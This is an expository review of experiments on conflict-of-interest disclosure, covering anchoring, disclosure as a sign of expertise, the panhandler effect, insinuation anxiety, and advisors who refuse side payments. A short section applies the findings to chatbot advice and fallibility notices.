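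Loyalty can't be the whole explanation, because people also neglect the interests of strangers. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports experiments with 105 students, 110 people recruited online and 105 members of the Australian public. Participants read about a scientific claim and a critic who disputed it. The experimenters varied whether the critic had relevant expertise and whether he had a vested interest. All three groups found the original claim more believable when the critic lacked expertise. A vested interest affected what the students believed, but the other two groups largely ignored it. Many people apparently find it easier to take account of an advisor's expertise than of a conflict of interest.

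Even someone who takes a conflict of interest seriously may be unable to work out how much it has biased the advice. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (2026) describes the EXCEL trial, which compared stents, which cardiologists insert, with bypass operations, which surgeons perform, as treatments for narrowed heart arteries. After five years, the combined rate of death, stroke or heart attack was similar in both groups, but deaths from all causes were more common with stents. The manuscript played down these extra deaths, and the chair of the trial's surgical committee resigned. The European association of heart surgeons later withdrew from a guideline it shared with the cardiologists. Specialists with access to the data couldn't agree on a fair summary of it, so a patient can't tell how much to discount a cardiologist's advice.

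### Removing the bias

Even after a client settles on an amount to subtract, the advisor's figure can still influence him. Psychologists call this effect of a number on later estimates *anchoring*. Cain describes a demonstration by Russo and Schoemaker, who asked people to add 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and treat the result as a year. People then said whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after that year, and estimated the actual date (451). The phone numbers strongly influenced their estimates. According to Cain, people construct most such estimates on the spot rather than retrieve them from memory, and whatever number is at hand can serve as a starting point.

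A source can sway people even when they know it wants to influence them. In a mock trial that Cain cites, the plaintiff asked for damages of either $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million. Although the judge instructed the jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence, the median awards were $15 million and $50 million, the bottom of each range. Experience does not reliably prevent this either. Professional real estate agents valued a house higher when researchers raised its listing price.

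These two examples somewhat overstate the error, because a listing price or a claim for damages may contain some information, and it can be reasonable to give it some weight. A phone number contains no information about Attila, so any influence it has is a mistake. Advice from a conflicted advisor is more like the listing price. The client has to remove the slant while keeping what the advisor knows, which is harder than ignoring a number.

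Beliefs can be as hard to disregard as numbers. Cain points to studies in which people changed their beliefs because of some evidence and then learned that the evidence was worthless. Their beliefs did not return to where they had started. One likely reason is that people who hear a claim think of reasons why it might be true, and those reasons remain after the evidence is discredited. A client who hears an advisor say that a fund has excellent managers may recall the fund's good results last year. When he learns that the advisor earns a commission, he may discount the praise but still remember the results. Trying not to think about something can even make people think about it more often.

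Cain and Don Moore tested whether a disclosure of manipulative intent weakens anchoring. They asked 112 students a series of factual questions, with three prizes of $100 and better chances of winning for more accurate answers. Before answering, each student said whether the true value was above or below a suggested one, which was either 50% too high or 50% too low. For the population of the United States, then 281 million, the suggestion was 422 million or 141 million. Each student also read one of four disclosures about where the suggestions came from:

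- someone who wanted the student's answer to be artificially high
- someone who wanted it to be artificially low
- a random process
- someone who "may have been trying" to push the answer one way or the other, a vague wording modeled on the disclosures of financial firms.

The suggestions had a large effect on students' answers, which averaged 0.35 standard deviations above the mean after high suggestions and 0.35 below it after low ones. None of the disclosures had a significant effect on the answers overall or on how much the suggestions influenced them. Students who read that someone was trying to manipulate them were not detectably less influenced than those who read that the numbers were random.

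Cain reports this study only in his dissertation, in a single paragraph, and lists it as an unwritten experiment. The study can't settle whether warnings help, because it had no comparison group without a disclosure. The two suggestions and four disclosures make eight combinations, with about 14 students in each if Cain and Moore divided them evenly. With groups this small, a disclosure could have removed a fair part of the suggestion's pull without producing a statistically significant result. Some combinations were also odd. A student who saw the figure of 141 million might read that its source wanted a high answer, and if he believed this, he had reason to guess even lower. Anchoring remained strong despite the disclosures, which agrees with the research on random numbers, but the study doesn't show that the disclosures had no effect.

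Anchoring would help explain why Robertson's participants did no better when they knew the average size of the bias, because they still saw the inflated figure. A second, honest advisor may have helped them partly by giving them another number to start from.

### When disclosure raises trust

Besides failing to make people suspicious enough, disclosure can make them trust the advisor more. Cain gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug and tells the patient that its maker funds her research. The patient may conclude that the doctor is unusually open or must know the drug well, and Cain grants that the patient may be right. He also cites evidence that investors find managers more credible, at least for a while, after the managers disclose bad news about earnings.

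Disclosure can move an advisee closer to the advice even if he corrects for the bias. Suppose his first estimate is 100, the advice is 160, and he thinks that he and the advisor are equally accurate, each with a standard deviation of 20. He gives the advice a weight of 0.5 and settles on 130. After a disclosure, he believes that the advice is 10 too high, but also that the advisor is an expert whose standard deviation is only 10. He now treats the advice as 150, gives it a weight of 0.8 and settles on 140. Whether this shift is a mistake depends on whether the advisor is more accurate than he had thought.

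Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found in one field study and five experiments that disclosing a conflict of interest can make readers trust a blogger more. Several of the experiments used a post about making a small apartment seem bigger from The College Prepster, a popular blog by a recent graduate named Carly. The post praised Apartment Guide, a website for renters. The researchers randomly assigned readers aged 18 to 24 to see the post with or without a sentence in large bold type saying that Apartment Guide had sponsored the post and paid Carly to review its site. Readers who saw the disclosure trusted Carly more, especially her expertise, and were more inclined to share the post, visit the website and take her advice.

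The researchers argue that most readers process the disclosure automatically. They take in that a company has paid Carly, which makes her seem worth paying, but they don't consider how the payment might affect what she writes. Fewer than half could recall the disclosure afterwards, which is consistent with this explanation, though people also forget things they have thought about.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers asked some readers to write down their thoughts about the disclosure. Compared with readers who saw no disclosure, only these readers thought Carly was more biased. They also found the post less persuasive than other readers of the disclosure did, but often no less persuasive than readers who saw no disclosure. In these cases, thinking about the disclosure only undid its unwanted effect. Sah says on the BETA podcast that placing the disclosure at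 the top of the post, to encourage such thinking, helped less than the researchers had hoped. Asking people to think about the disclosure had a much larger effect, but bloggers have little reason to ask their readers to do so.

The field study covered more than 150,000 posts from 99 influential fashion and beauty blogs over two years. Only 346 contained a disclosure, and the comments below them were more positive than those below other posts. This evidence is weaker than the experiments, because bloggers chose which posts to accept money for and which payments to disclose. Sponsored posts may have differed in other ways that readers liked.

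Disclosing a sponsorship can also reduce trust. *Effects of Different Sponsorship Disclosure Message Types on Consumers’ Trust and Attitudes* reports an experiment in which disclosure made people trust a product reviewer less.

### Surgeons who admit their bias

Disclosure also raised trust when much more was at stake. Surgeons tend to recommend surgery, and some tell patients so. This tendency is a *specialty bias*, a preference for the treatment an advisor knows and provides. It can exist without a conflict of interest, although a surgeon may also earn money by operating. In *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016) studied these disclosures in recorded consultations and in an experiment.

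The recordings came from four US veterans' hospitals, where 219 men discussed a diagnosis of early prostate cancer with their surgeons. In 35 of the consultations, the surgeon acknowledged a bias toward surgery. These 35 patients had been no more inclined toward surgery than the others beforehand, but a much larger share of them chose it.

In the experiment, 447 men without the disease watched videos of an actor playing a surgeon who described surgery and radiation. Some of the men, chosen at random, also saw a clip in which the surgeon admitted his bias. In the table below, the counts of patients and the share of men who thought the surgeon was biased come from the University of Utah. The men's treatment choices and trust ratings come from a medical news report, *Disclosure of Specialty Bias Shown to Impact Treatment Outcomes* (2016).

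| | Bias disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who chose surgery | 71% (25 of 35) | 26% (47 of 184) |
| Men in the experiment who chose surgery | 74% | 65% |
| Men in the experiment who thought the surgeon biased | 66% | 40% |
| Trust in the surgeon in the experiment (out of 7) | 5.65 | 5.44 |

Disclosure probably caused only part of the large difference among real patients. Sah and colleagues found that surgeons who disclosed their bias also recommended surgery more strongly. Admitting the bias may have made them feel freer to push for surgery, as moral licensing would predict. Or surgeons who already felt strongly about operating may have been more likely to mention their bias. Based on the raw percentages, patients who heard a disclosure were 2.8 times as likely to choose surgery. The news report gives a ratio of 2.07 (95% confidence interval 1.47 to 2.92), presumably after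 adjustment for differences between the patients, such as disease stage. Because there were only 35 disclosures, the result also depends on which remarks the researchers counted as disclosures.

The effect was much smaller in the experiment, which isolates the effect of the disclosure. The share who chose surgery rose by about 9 percentage points. Trust rose by 0.21 points, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation if the two groups were about equal in size. Both differences were statistically significant, though the difference in trust only barely. The men were also no more likely to say they would get a second opinion from a radiation oncologist before deciding.

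It is hard to say whether the disclosure harmed anyone, because the treatments are similarly effective. A man who chose surgery because he thought his surgeon especially competent may have been just as well off. But if the surgeons meant the disclosure to help patients weigh the alternatives more evenly, it had the opposite effect.

The surgeon's words may explain much of the result. In the additional clip, he reminded the patient, "I am a surgeon, so I know more about surgery than radiation." The researchers took this line from a real consultation, but it is as much a claim to expertise as an admission of bias. A patient could reasonably take it to mean that the surgeon knew surgery well. The patient should also have inferred, though this is less obvious, that the surgeon's comparison of surgery with radiation was less reliable.

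Automatic processing explains the blog results better than the surgeon results. Carly's readers did not see her as more biased unless the researchers asked them to think about the disclosure. The men who watched the surgeon saw more bias without being asked, yet on average they still trusted him more. Evidently, what the disclosure suggested about his competence outweighed the bias they noticed.

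The effect of a disclosure therefore seems to depend on what it reveals about the advisor's competence, as well as on how much attention it gets. A surgeon's specialty is evidence of training, and a company's decision to pay a blogger may look like an endorsement. In experiments where trust falls, the advisor typically discloses that she earns more if the advisee takes her advice, which reveals a motive but nothing about her skill. People may still follow such advice for reasons unrelated to trust. Participants in these experiments also have little else to read or think about, whereas Carly's readers had a whole article.

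Studies usually differ in both the content of the disclosure and the attention it gets, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. An experiment could separate them by keeping the surgeon's video and changing only the admission, so that he says he earns more when patients choose surgery. If trust then fell, the claim to expertise would be the likely reason trust rose in the original experiment.

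## Why people follow advice they trust less

People can doubt an advisor and still do what she recommends because refusing her is unpleasant. Some people cross the street to avoid a beggar because they would find it hard to refuse him in person. Similarly, when an advisor discloses her bonus, her client may hear a request to help her earn it, even if she only means to inform him. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, call the resulting pressure to follow the advice the *panhandler effect*.

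A made-up example shows how trust can fall while compliance rises. A client thinks the fund his advisor recommends is worth $50 less to him than another one. He would pay only $20 to avoid the awkwardness of refusing, so he refuses. If the advisor first discloses that she earns a bonus when he buys the fund, he suspects it is worth $70 less. But refusing would now also mean denying her the bonus while she looks on, and he would pay $90 to avoid that. He buys the fund, though he trusts the advice less.

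### The first die-roll experiment

Sah and colleagues recruited 240 members of the public at a truck parked in Pittsburgh and paired them with strangers, one as advisor and one as advisee. The advisee had to choose between two lotteries, A and B, each of which let him roll a die to win one of six prizes. The best prize was a $20 Amazon voucher in A and a $5 voucher in B. In a pretest without advisors, 98% of people preferred A.

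In 27 pairs, the advisor got a die-roll of her own whatever the advisee chose. In these pairs, 93% of advisors recommended A, and 93% of advisees chose it. In the other 93 pairs, the advisor got a roll only if the advisee chose B. In 41 of these pairs, she had to write out a statement saying so, which ended "so it is in my interest that you choose die B." In the remaining 52, she had instructions not to mention her incentive. Each advisor wrote down her recommendation before she met the advisee, then handed him the form and watched him circle his choice.

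The share of advisees who chose the worse lottery, B, was 42% when the conflict was hidden and 76% when the advisor disclosed it. Advisors who disclosed also recommended B somewhat more often (88% compared with 77%, not a significant difference), so it is fairer to compare only the advisees who were told to choose B. Among them, the share who did so rose from 53% to 81% with disclosure.

Afterwards, these advisees answered questions on scales from 1 to 5, out of the advisor's sight. With disclosure, they agreed less that the advisor had put their interests first (2.86, compared with 3.35 without it). They agreed more that they had wanted to help the advisor by following her advice (3.44 compared with 3.03) and that turning it down was or would have been uncomfortable (3.14 compared with 2.57).

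Ignorance does not explain these choices. The form listed every prize in both lotteries, so advisees knew as much as their advisors, and on average they rated A as more attractive. These advisors had no expertise, so the explanation for the surgeons and the blogger, that disclosure works as a sign of expertise, does not apply here. Advisees also did not seem to be rewarding candor, since they rated advisors who disclosed as no more honest than those who did not.

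However, the advisees may have been generous. People in the pretest would have paid about $30 for all six prizes in A and about $11 for those in B, so a single roll was worth about $5 in A and a little under $2 in B. An advisee who chose B therefore gave up about $3, and his advisor gained a roll worth about $5, since she could pick A. (Of the advisors who won a roll this way, 62% of those who had disclosed picked A, compared with 33% of those who had not, which fits moral licensing.) A kind stranger might willingly accept that exchange. But advisees who received a disclosure were less pleased with their choice and liked their advisor slightly less, so Sah and colleagues conclude that they helped reluctantly. This evidence is only suggestive, since a willing helper might also regret missing the better prizes.

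Disclosure can lower trust in an honest advisor even though it can increase compliance with a dishonest one. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, found that disclosure made people think worse of an advisor's character even when her advice was good and they had all the information they needed to see that. They judged her less harshly when they learned that the conflict was beyond her control. When she recommended something against her own interest, disclosure also gave people a reason to trust her more, and the net effect depended on which influence was stronger.

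### Changing who discloses and who is watching

Sah and colleagues ran five more experiments with nearly the same procedure. The table shows how many advisees chose the worse lottery when their advisors recommended it.

| Experiment | Conflict hidden | Advisor disclosed it | Outside source disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original | 53% | 81% | |
| 2. More valuable prizes | 36% | 82% | |
| 3. Outside source | | 84% | 52% |
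| 4. Outside source, advisor aware of it | | 92% | 72% |
| 4. Outside source, advisor unaware of it | | | 47% |
| 5. Choice in private | 15% | 59% | |
| 5. Choice in front of the advisor | 28% | 88% | |
| 5. The same advisees, after a chance to revise in private | 28% | 50% | |
| 6. Advisor knows more | 64% | 87% | |

The second experiment, with 62 pairs, mostly students, tested whether people would still give in if it cost them more. The top prize in A was now a $50 voucher. Fewer advisees chose B when the conflict was hidden, but disclosure again brought the share above 80%. The stakes were still low, as the expected cost of choosing B rose only from about $2.50 to $5, based on a total difference in face value between the A and B prizes of $15 in the first experiment and about $30 in the second. Even that increase is doubtful, because in the pretests people would have paid about $19 more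 for A's prizes in the first experiment and about $18 more in the second.

The client in the example would not buy the fund if the loss outweighed the discomfort of refusing. Sah and colleagues respond that raising the stakes tenfold has changed behavior little in most comparable economic games, though they cite an exception. They add that advisors outside the laboratory have more to gain, and so more reason to apply pressure, and that it is harder to refuse someone in a lasting relationship. These are reasons to expect the effect with larger sums, but their experiments do not test larger sums.

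The third and fourth experiments provide the best evidence that the pressure is social. In the third, with 72 pairs, some advisees learned about the conflict from the advisor, and others read the same facts in a note on their instructions. Both groups trusted the advice about equally, but 84% followed the bad advice after the advisor's disclosure, compared with 52% after the note. A simple wish to help the advisor win a prize should not produce this difference, because both groups knew about her incentive.

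That experiment left open what the advisee thought his advisor knew, so the fourth experiment, with 126 pairs, used two versions of the note. Compliance was 72% when the advisee was told that his advisor knew he had this information, and 47% when he was told that she did not. An advisee whose advisor is unaware of the note can reject her advice without seeming to deny her a favor. Compliance was highest, at 92%, when she disclosed the conflict herself, so her telling him added pressure beyond that of both of them knowing.

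Advisees' reports of pressure match only part of this pattern. They reported clearly more pressure when the advisor disclosed the conflict than when a note did, but their ratings were nearly the same for the two notes. Throughout the series, Sah and colleagues also used statistical models to estimate how much of the effect reported pressure explained, and usually found that it explained much of it. Those estimates deserve less weight than the differences in choices because advisees rated the pressure after choosing, and someone who had taken the worse lottery may have been looking for a way to explain that choice.

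In the fifth experiment, with 139 pairs, the advisor left before the advisee's choice was final. She could do so because her reward was now a $5 voucher that the researchers emailed days later. Some advisees chose only after she had gone, while others chose in front of her and could revise their choice once she had left. Among those who first followed the advice in front of her, 43% changed their choice if the conflict had been disclosed, and none did if it had been hidden. The advisees knew beforehand that they could revise, so some may have followed the advice at first without meaning to stick with it. But they initially followed it at about the same rate as advisees in the experiments that didn't allow revision.

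Disclosure raised compliance from 15% to 59% even among advisees who made their only choice in private. They may still have felt pressure, because they had already met the advisor and she would learn their choice from whether she received a voucher. Some may also have thought that a $5 voucher for her was worth a small sacrifice. The experiment cannot separate lingering pressure from this kind of generosity, but the result weakens the claim that advisees helped only because someone was watching.

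In the sixth experiment, with 66 pairs, each lottery included a mystery prize, and only the advisor knew that it was one Twix bar in A and two in B. Disclosure still raised compliance, from 64% to 87%, and lowered trust. But the advisors' extra knowledge was small compared with that of a doctor or fund manager. When advisees depend heavily on an advisor, most may follow her advice even without disclosure, which would leave less room for disclosure to increase compliance.

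### When refusing sounds like an accusation

The panhandler effect should be weaker in medicine, because patients expect doctors to serve them and may see no reason to help a doctor earn a fee. But they may fear insulting her. A patient might decline to join a clinical trial because he dislikes risk or is satisfied with his current drug. Once the doctor has said that she earns a fee for each patient she refers, both are aware that he might also be declining because he distrusts her. *Insinuation anxiety* is reluctance to reject advice because rejection might imply that the advisor is corrupt.

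Buying a used car illustrates the difference. If a dealer says he needs one more sale to keep his job, the buyer feels pressure to help him. Refusing doesn't insinuate anything about the dealer, since both of them already know that dealers act in their own interest. But if a close friend is selling the car and calls it a bargain, refusing suggests that the buyer doubts the friend's good faith.

After the die-roll experiments, the same researchers tested insinuation anxiety in four more experiments. In the first, 112 people recruited online imagined being patients and listened to a recorded doctor recommend a clinical trial. Some also heard him disclose his referral fee. They trusted him less than the others did (3.68 compared with 4.02 out of 5) and worried more that turning him down would signal that they thought he was biased (3.13 compared with 2.41). They were about as likely as the others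 to say they would follow his advice, possibly because the loss of trust and the added pressure to comply canceled out.

The second experiment, with 785 people, compared ways of disclosing. The doctor recommended either an early colonoscopy, for which he would receive a payment, or surgery at a center he partly owned. Some participants heard him disclose his financial interest, apparently voluntarily. Others heard the same words but also read that the law required him to say them. A third group read the disclosure on a sheet from the clinic's director, which a receptionist gave them before the appointment.

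| Mean rating (1 to 5) | No disclosure | Doctor, voluntary | Doctor, required by law | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.91 | 3.41 | 3.47 | 3.32 |
| Insinuation anxiety | 2.28 | 2.73 | 2.78 | 2.54 |
| Wish to help the doctor | 3.10 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.70 |
| Likelihood of following the advice | 3.73 | 3.14 | 3.25 | 2.89 |

Making the disclosure mandatory changed almost nothing. A legal requirement explains why the doctor mentioned the payment, but a patient's refusal can still suggest that the payment influenced him. The clinic's sheet caused less anxiety than the doctor's own disclosure, though the difference was statistically significant only when compared with the mandatory version. The sheet also caused the largest drop in people's willingness to follow the advice. Every form of disclosure made people less eager to help the doctor, so the panhandler effect cannot explain the added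 anxiety.

In the third experiment, 485 university alumni heard a doctor recommend a trial that he was helping to run. He would receive no fee, but enrolling the patient would help him publish the results. Disclosing this interest also lowered trust and raised insinuation anxiety, without changing the alumni's wish to help him. It made little difference whether he said that many other patients were eligible or that he was only a few participants short. This was a weak test of whether the size of a conflict matters, because a separate group rated the two conflicts almost equally large (5.4 and 5.8 out of 7). A doctor who said he had nothing to gain earned more trust and caused less anxiety than one who said nothing about his interests.

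In both of these experiments, people said that disclosure would make them less likely to follow the doctor's advice. But they were only imagining the conversation, and people tend to underestimate how strongly emotions such as anxiety will affect them. The researchers therefore ran the fourth experiment on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island, where 253 passengers dealt with a real advisor.

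In an experiment, a man offered ferry passengers $5 to fill in a short survey. They could keep the $5 or swap it for a lottery that paid between nothing and $10, and the man earned 50 cents for each passenger who chose the lottery. When he gave no advice, 8% of passengers chose the lottery. When he recommended it, 20% did, and when he added that he would get a small bonus if they chose it, 42% did. In another group, he recommended the lottery but mentioned that it carried some risk, and 17% chose it. The extra conversation alone therefore does not explain the large effect of disclosing the bonus.

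The ferry experiment shows the rise in compliance more clearly than its cause. Trust fell (from 5.19 to 4.75 out of 7), but the increase in insinuation anxiety narrowly missed significance (from 2.59 to 2.89, *p* = .07), and the panhandler effect did not change significantly. One of the two questions about insinuation anxiety asked whether passengers felt uncomfortable because they suspected bias, so any effective warning might raise scores on it. Choosing the lottery also cost passengers little, because it paid $4.72 on average.

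The effect appeared only among women. Disclosure raised the share of women who took the lottery from 15% to 47%, while the share of men was 32% without disclosure and 29% with it. The researchers had not predicted this difference. One man gave all the advice, and women may have been responding to his apparent authority or to something particular about him, so the result is a poor basis for general claims about gender.

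### How much depends on facing a person

Disclosure increased compliance when advisees met an advisor in person, and left it unchanged or reduced it when they listened to a recording. That contrast suggests a person's presence matters, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The recordings featured doctors and imaginary treatments, while the in-person advisors offered lotteries with real prizes.

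In the fourth die-roll experiment, all advisees met their advisor and chose in front of her, yet compliance ranged from 47% to 92% depending on who had disclosed the conflict and whether she knew it had been disclosed. Meeting face to face is therefore not enough to produce the full effect. The advisor's presence matters most when she has disclosed her interest herself and will see a refusal as a response to it. The fifth experiment shows that she doesn't have to be present when the advisee decides, if he has already met her and expects her to learn what he chose.

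All the advisees in the die-roll experiments met their advisor. The closest comparison is the coin-jar experiment, where students received written advice from anonymous advisors, and disclosure did not seem to draw their estimates toward that advice. The burden that Sah and colleagues describe is therefore best established for conversations between people, and we can't assume it arises wherever a conflict is disclosed.

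### Giving people room to refuse

Based on their results, Sah and colleagues recommend that someone other than the advisor disclose the conflict. They also say advisees should have an easy, impersonal way to say no, and should not have to decide in front of the advisor right after hearing her recommendation. For example, a clinic could mail the disclosure before an appointment and let patients decline a trial on a form a few days later.

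There is good evidence that disclosure by an outside source reduces pressure, but it is less clear that it protects anyone. In the die-roll experiments, about half of the advisees still followed bad advice after reading the outside note, similar to the 53% who did so in the first experiment when they knew nothing of the conflict. None of the experiments directly compared an outside disclosure with no disclosure, and the prizes varied slightly between them. The note may therefore have avoided the harm of a personal disclosure without being any better than no disclosure. People were less inclined to follow the doctor after reading the clinic's sheet than after no disclosure, but they were only imagining the choice, and the recommendation might have been sound.

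Time away from the advisor has similar limits. After advisees had revised their choices, 50% of those who had received a disclosure still took the worse lottery, compared with 28% of those who had not. That difference was no longer significant, but the comparison included only 49 people, so a considerable effect could have remained. Final compliance after disclosure was similar with a cooling-off period (50%) and with a private decision from the start (59%), so the die-roll results are no reason to prefer either.

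Hospitals and lawmakers have used outside disclosure on a larger scale. The Cleveland Clinic mailed its letters before appointments partly to spare patients this pressure, and the letters did not change patients' trust. A 2010 US law requires companies to report payments to doctors on a public website, which avoids an awkward conversation but informs only the patients who look. In a 2017 study by Hwong, Sah and Lehmann, only 8% of participants found their own doctor's entry on a site that lists such payments.

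### Written notices and software

These results suggest that a written notice about a commission should create less pressure than the same words spoken by an advisor. The reader of a comparison website can close the page without having to explain why. The notice could still lower his trust, but he would be freer to act on his doubts. Some wording may still create pressure, though. A blogger who writes that purchases through her links help pay her rent comes close to asking for a favor, even if she never learns who refused.

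The inference is stronger for software, which has no income to lose and no reputation for honesty that a user might be afraid to question. A user may still feel some obligation to the people who profit from it. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) provides the nearest test. Investors chose between two index funds, one certain to leave them with less money, after consulting a chatbot instructed to promote one of the funds. Some investors used a chatbot from a "bank", played by another participant, and learned that this participant's bonus depended on their choice.

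Disclosing the bonus did not detectably change compliance. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors who knew about the bonus chose the better one, compared with 34.4% of those who consulted a chatbot unconnected to any bank. The standard error of that difference was 4 percentage points, so the experiment would very probably have detected an effect as large as those in the die-roll experiments. However, investors were not told which fund earned the bank its bonus, so they could only guess that following the recommendation would do the bank a favor. The result is consistent with the idea that software creates little social pressure, but the experiment did not test that directly.

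Indirect evidence also suggests that commercial motives can count against AI advice more than human advice. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026), Farmer and Harding found that explicit signals of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products recommended by AI, relative to products recommended by humans. One possible explanation is that a disclosure from software lowers trust without making it awkward to refuse the advice, but people might also judge a machine's motives more harshly for other reasons.

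Fallibility notices should create even less pressure to follow advice. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't identify anyone who gains from the user's choice, so users have no one to do a favor for, and they can reject an answer as wrong without accusing anyone of corruption.

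## When disclosure makes advice better

In the coin, house and die-roll experiments, the researchers assigned the advisors their conflicts of interest. Outside the laboratory, many advisors can avoid such conflicts. A doctor can decline a drug company's dinner, and a financial planner can charge by the hour instead of taking commissions. An advisor who knows she will have to tell her clients about the money may decide not to take it.

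### Advisors who can turn the money down

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested this idea in three experiments. The advisor learned how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled. The advisee saw only nine dots, received the advisor's suggested number, and earned $5 if his estimate was within 10 of the correct number.

In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, advisors could not avoid the conflict. They earned $5 if the advisee's estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Disclosure made the advice worse, as it had with the coins. Advisors overstated the number of dots by an average of 29 when the conflict was hidden and 92 when they had to disclose it. The advisees' average overestimate rose from 14 dots to 100.

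Disclosure improved the advice in the other two experiments, where advisors could refuse the conflict. An advisor who accepted it earned $10 if the estimate was at least 100 too high, while one who refused it earned $5 if the estimate was accurate. In the third experiment, some advisors could also choose whether to disclose, and their advisees learned if they had chosen not to.

| | Advisors who accepted the conflict | Average overstatement in advice (dots) | Advisees within 10 dots | Advisee's average pay |
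|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 (101 pairs): no disclosure | 63% | 62 | 14% | $0.71 |
| Experiment 2: mandatory disclosure | 33% | 8 | 35% | $1.73 |
| Experiment 3 (248 pairs): no disclosure | 39% | 57 | 30% | $1.49 |
| Experiment 3: mandatory disclosure | 16% | 23 | 51% | $2.53 |
| Experiment 3: voluntary disclosure | 24% | 32 | 52% | $2.59 |

Advisees did better mainly because fewer advisors had a conflict, not because disclosure helped advisees correct for biased advice. In the third experiment, advisors who accepted the conflict overstated the number by about 145 dots whether or not they had to disclose it. With mandatory disclosure, the average overstatement fell from 57 dots to 23, the drop expected if only the share of advisors who accepted had changed. The few advisees whose advisors accepted the conflict and had to disclose it did no better than those who were not told of a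 conflict. They overestimated by 93 dots and earned $0.36, compared with 89 dots and $0.52.

In the second experiment, advisors who refused the conflict of interest earned $1.79 on average, while those who accepted it earned $3.33. Of those who refused, 74% gave an ethical reason, but people like to give flattering reasons for their choices, and some may have refused because they thought honest advice was safer. When disclosure was voluntary, all 65 advisors who refused the conflict told their advisees so, mostly to show that they were trustworthy. More surprisingly, 11 of the 20 who accepted the conflict also disclosed it.

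Kartal and Tremewan (2018), in *An offer you can refuse*, worked out when an advisor does better by refusing a side payment. In their game, either "left" or "right" is the correct policy. The advisor knows which, while the advisee knows only that "right" is correct 60% of the time. If the advisor takes the side payment, she must recommend "right". She earns 6 points if the advisee follows her recommendation and 1 point for recommending the correct policy. The side payment is worth 5 points when "left" is correct and 2 when "right" is correct.

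| Advisor's points | "Left" is correct | "Right" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses payment, recommends the correct policy, advisee follows | 7 | 7 |
| Takes payment, advisee follows | 11 | 9 |
| Takes payment, advisee does not follow | 5 | 3 |

If the payment is hidden, the advisee can't treat paid advice differently from unpaid advice. The advisor therefore always takes the payment and recommends "right", and the advisee is correct 60% of the time. Disclosure allows a better equilibrium, in which advisees reject all paid advice, advisors refuse the payment, and every decision is correct. But disclosure doesn't guarantee that outcome, because advisors will keep taking the money if advisees keep following paid advice.

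The table also shows how often advisees must reject paid advice for advisers to earn more by being honest. If advisees always follow unpaid advice, they must reject paid advice more than two-thirds of the time when "left" is correct and more than one-third of the time when "right" is correct.

Kartal and Tremewan had people play the game for 40 rounds with changing partners. Mandatory disclosure made decisions more accurate when "left" was correct and had no effect when "right" was correct. The evidence for voluntary disclosure was weaker. Many advisees, though far fewer than half, distrusted paid advice. As advisors discovered this, more of them took the payment, and the benefit of disclosure shrank. Sah and Loewenstein's advisors made only one decision, so they could not learn how little a disclosed conflict would reduce trust in their advice.

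### What happened when payments to doctors became public

Laws that make drug companies reveal their payments to doctors provide a test outside the laboratory. Sah and Loewenstein point to the District of Columbia, where companies had to disclose their marketing costs and then spent less on marketing, including gifts to physicians, between 2007 and 2010. They can't tell whether doctors accepted less or companies offered less. The decline is also weak evidence for an effect of disclosure, because it happened in one place during a recession.

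They also argue that the reputational harm from disclosure grows with the temptation. A free pen does a doctor's reputation little harm, while a company-paid vacation is more tempting but looks much worse. Field studies that Cary Deck and Dustin Tracy review in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* suggest otherwise. In states that required public posting of payments, payments fell for physicians who accepted less than $100 and rose for those who accepted more. After the federal law took effect, average payments changed little, but companies paid larger sums to fewer doctors. Public disclosure may have deterred the doctors who had the least to lose by refusing.

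A Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. But doctors prescribed fewer generic drugs as well as branded ones, so it is unclear whether patients received better treatment or just less treatment.

An advisor can also keep a conflict of interest and avoid having to disclose it. Cain warns that a disclosure requirement can motivate advisors to avoid the technical conditions that trigger it, even if doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. The number of declared conflicts would then fall while the advice stayed as biased as before.

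### The penalty for disclosing and the credit for sacrifice

Advisors have reason to refuse a conflict of interest if clients think less of those who have one. But clients also think less of conflicted advisors who are honest, which Sah and Feiler call the disclosure penalty in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*. In their first experiment, 374 people chose between two lotteries presented as investment portfolios, A worth $17 on average and B worth $13. The advisor recommended A, the better one. Some participants also read that she would get a $10 bonus if they chose A.

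This advice was sound, but 33% of those who read the disclosure wanted a different advisor next time, compared with 14% of those who did not read one. Those who read it were also more likely to reject the recommendation and take the worse portfolio (15% compared with 7%). The effect on wanting a different advisor was no smaller in another experiment, in which the advisor seemed to disclose voluntarily. In that experiment, 50% wanted to change advisors after a disclosure, compared with 27% without one.

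The penalty also cost participants money. In the second experiment, they could take a guaranteed sum or whatever share of $10 their advisor had left them. The highest guaranteed sum they would turn down to rely on the advisor averaged $3.69 without disclosure and $3.13 with it.

Disclosure seems to hurt an advisor less when she gives up her bonus. In the fourth experiment, with 541 people, the advisor earned the bonus only if the client chose the worse portfolio. When she recommended that portfolio, disclosure raised the share of clients who wanted to replace her from 32% to 56%. When she recommended the better one, the share hardly changed (19% without disclosure and 20% with it). Sah and Feiler think that clients disliked her conflict of interest but gave her credit for resisting it, and that these two effects canceled out. They call the second effect the *altruistic signal*.

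If they are right, an advisor who resists a conflict should gain trust once clients stop blaming her for having it. In the fifth experiment, some participants read, along with the disclosure, that the researchers had assigned the bonus and the advisor had no control over it. Of these participants, 7% wanted a new advisor, compared with 18% of those who read the disclosure alone and 14% of those who read no disclosure. The difference between 7% and 14% was not significant, but participants who read the explanation rated the advisor as significantly more trustworthy than either of the other groups did.

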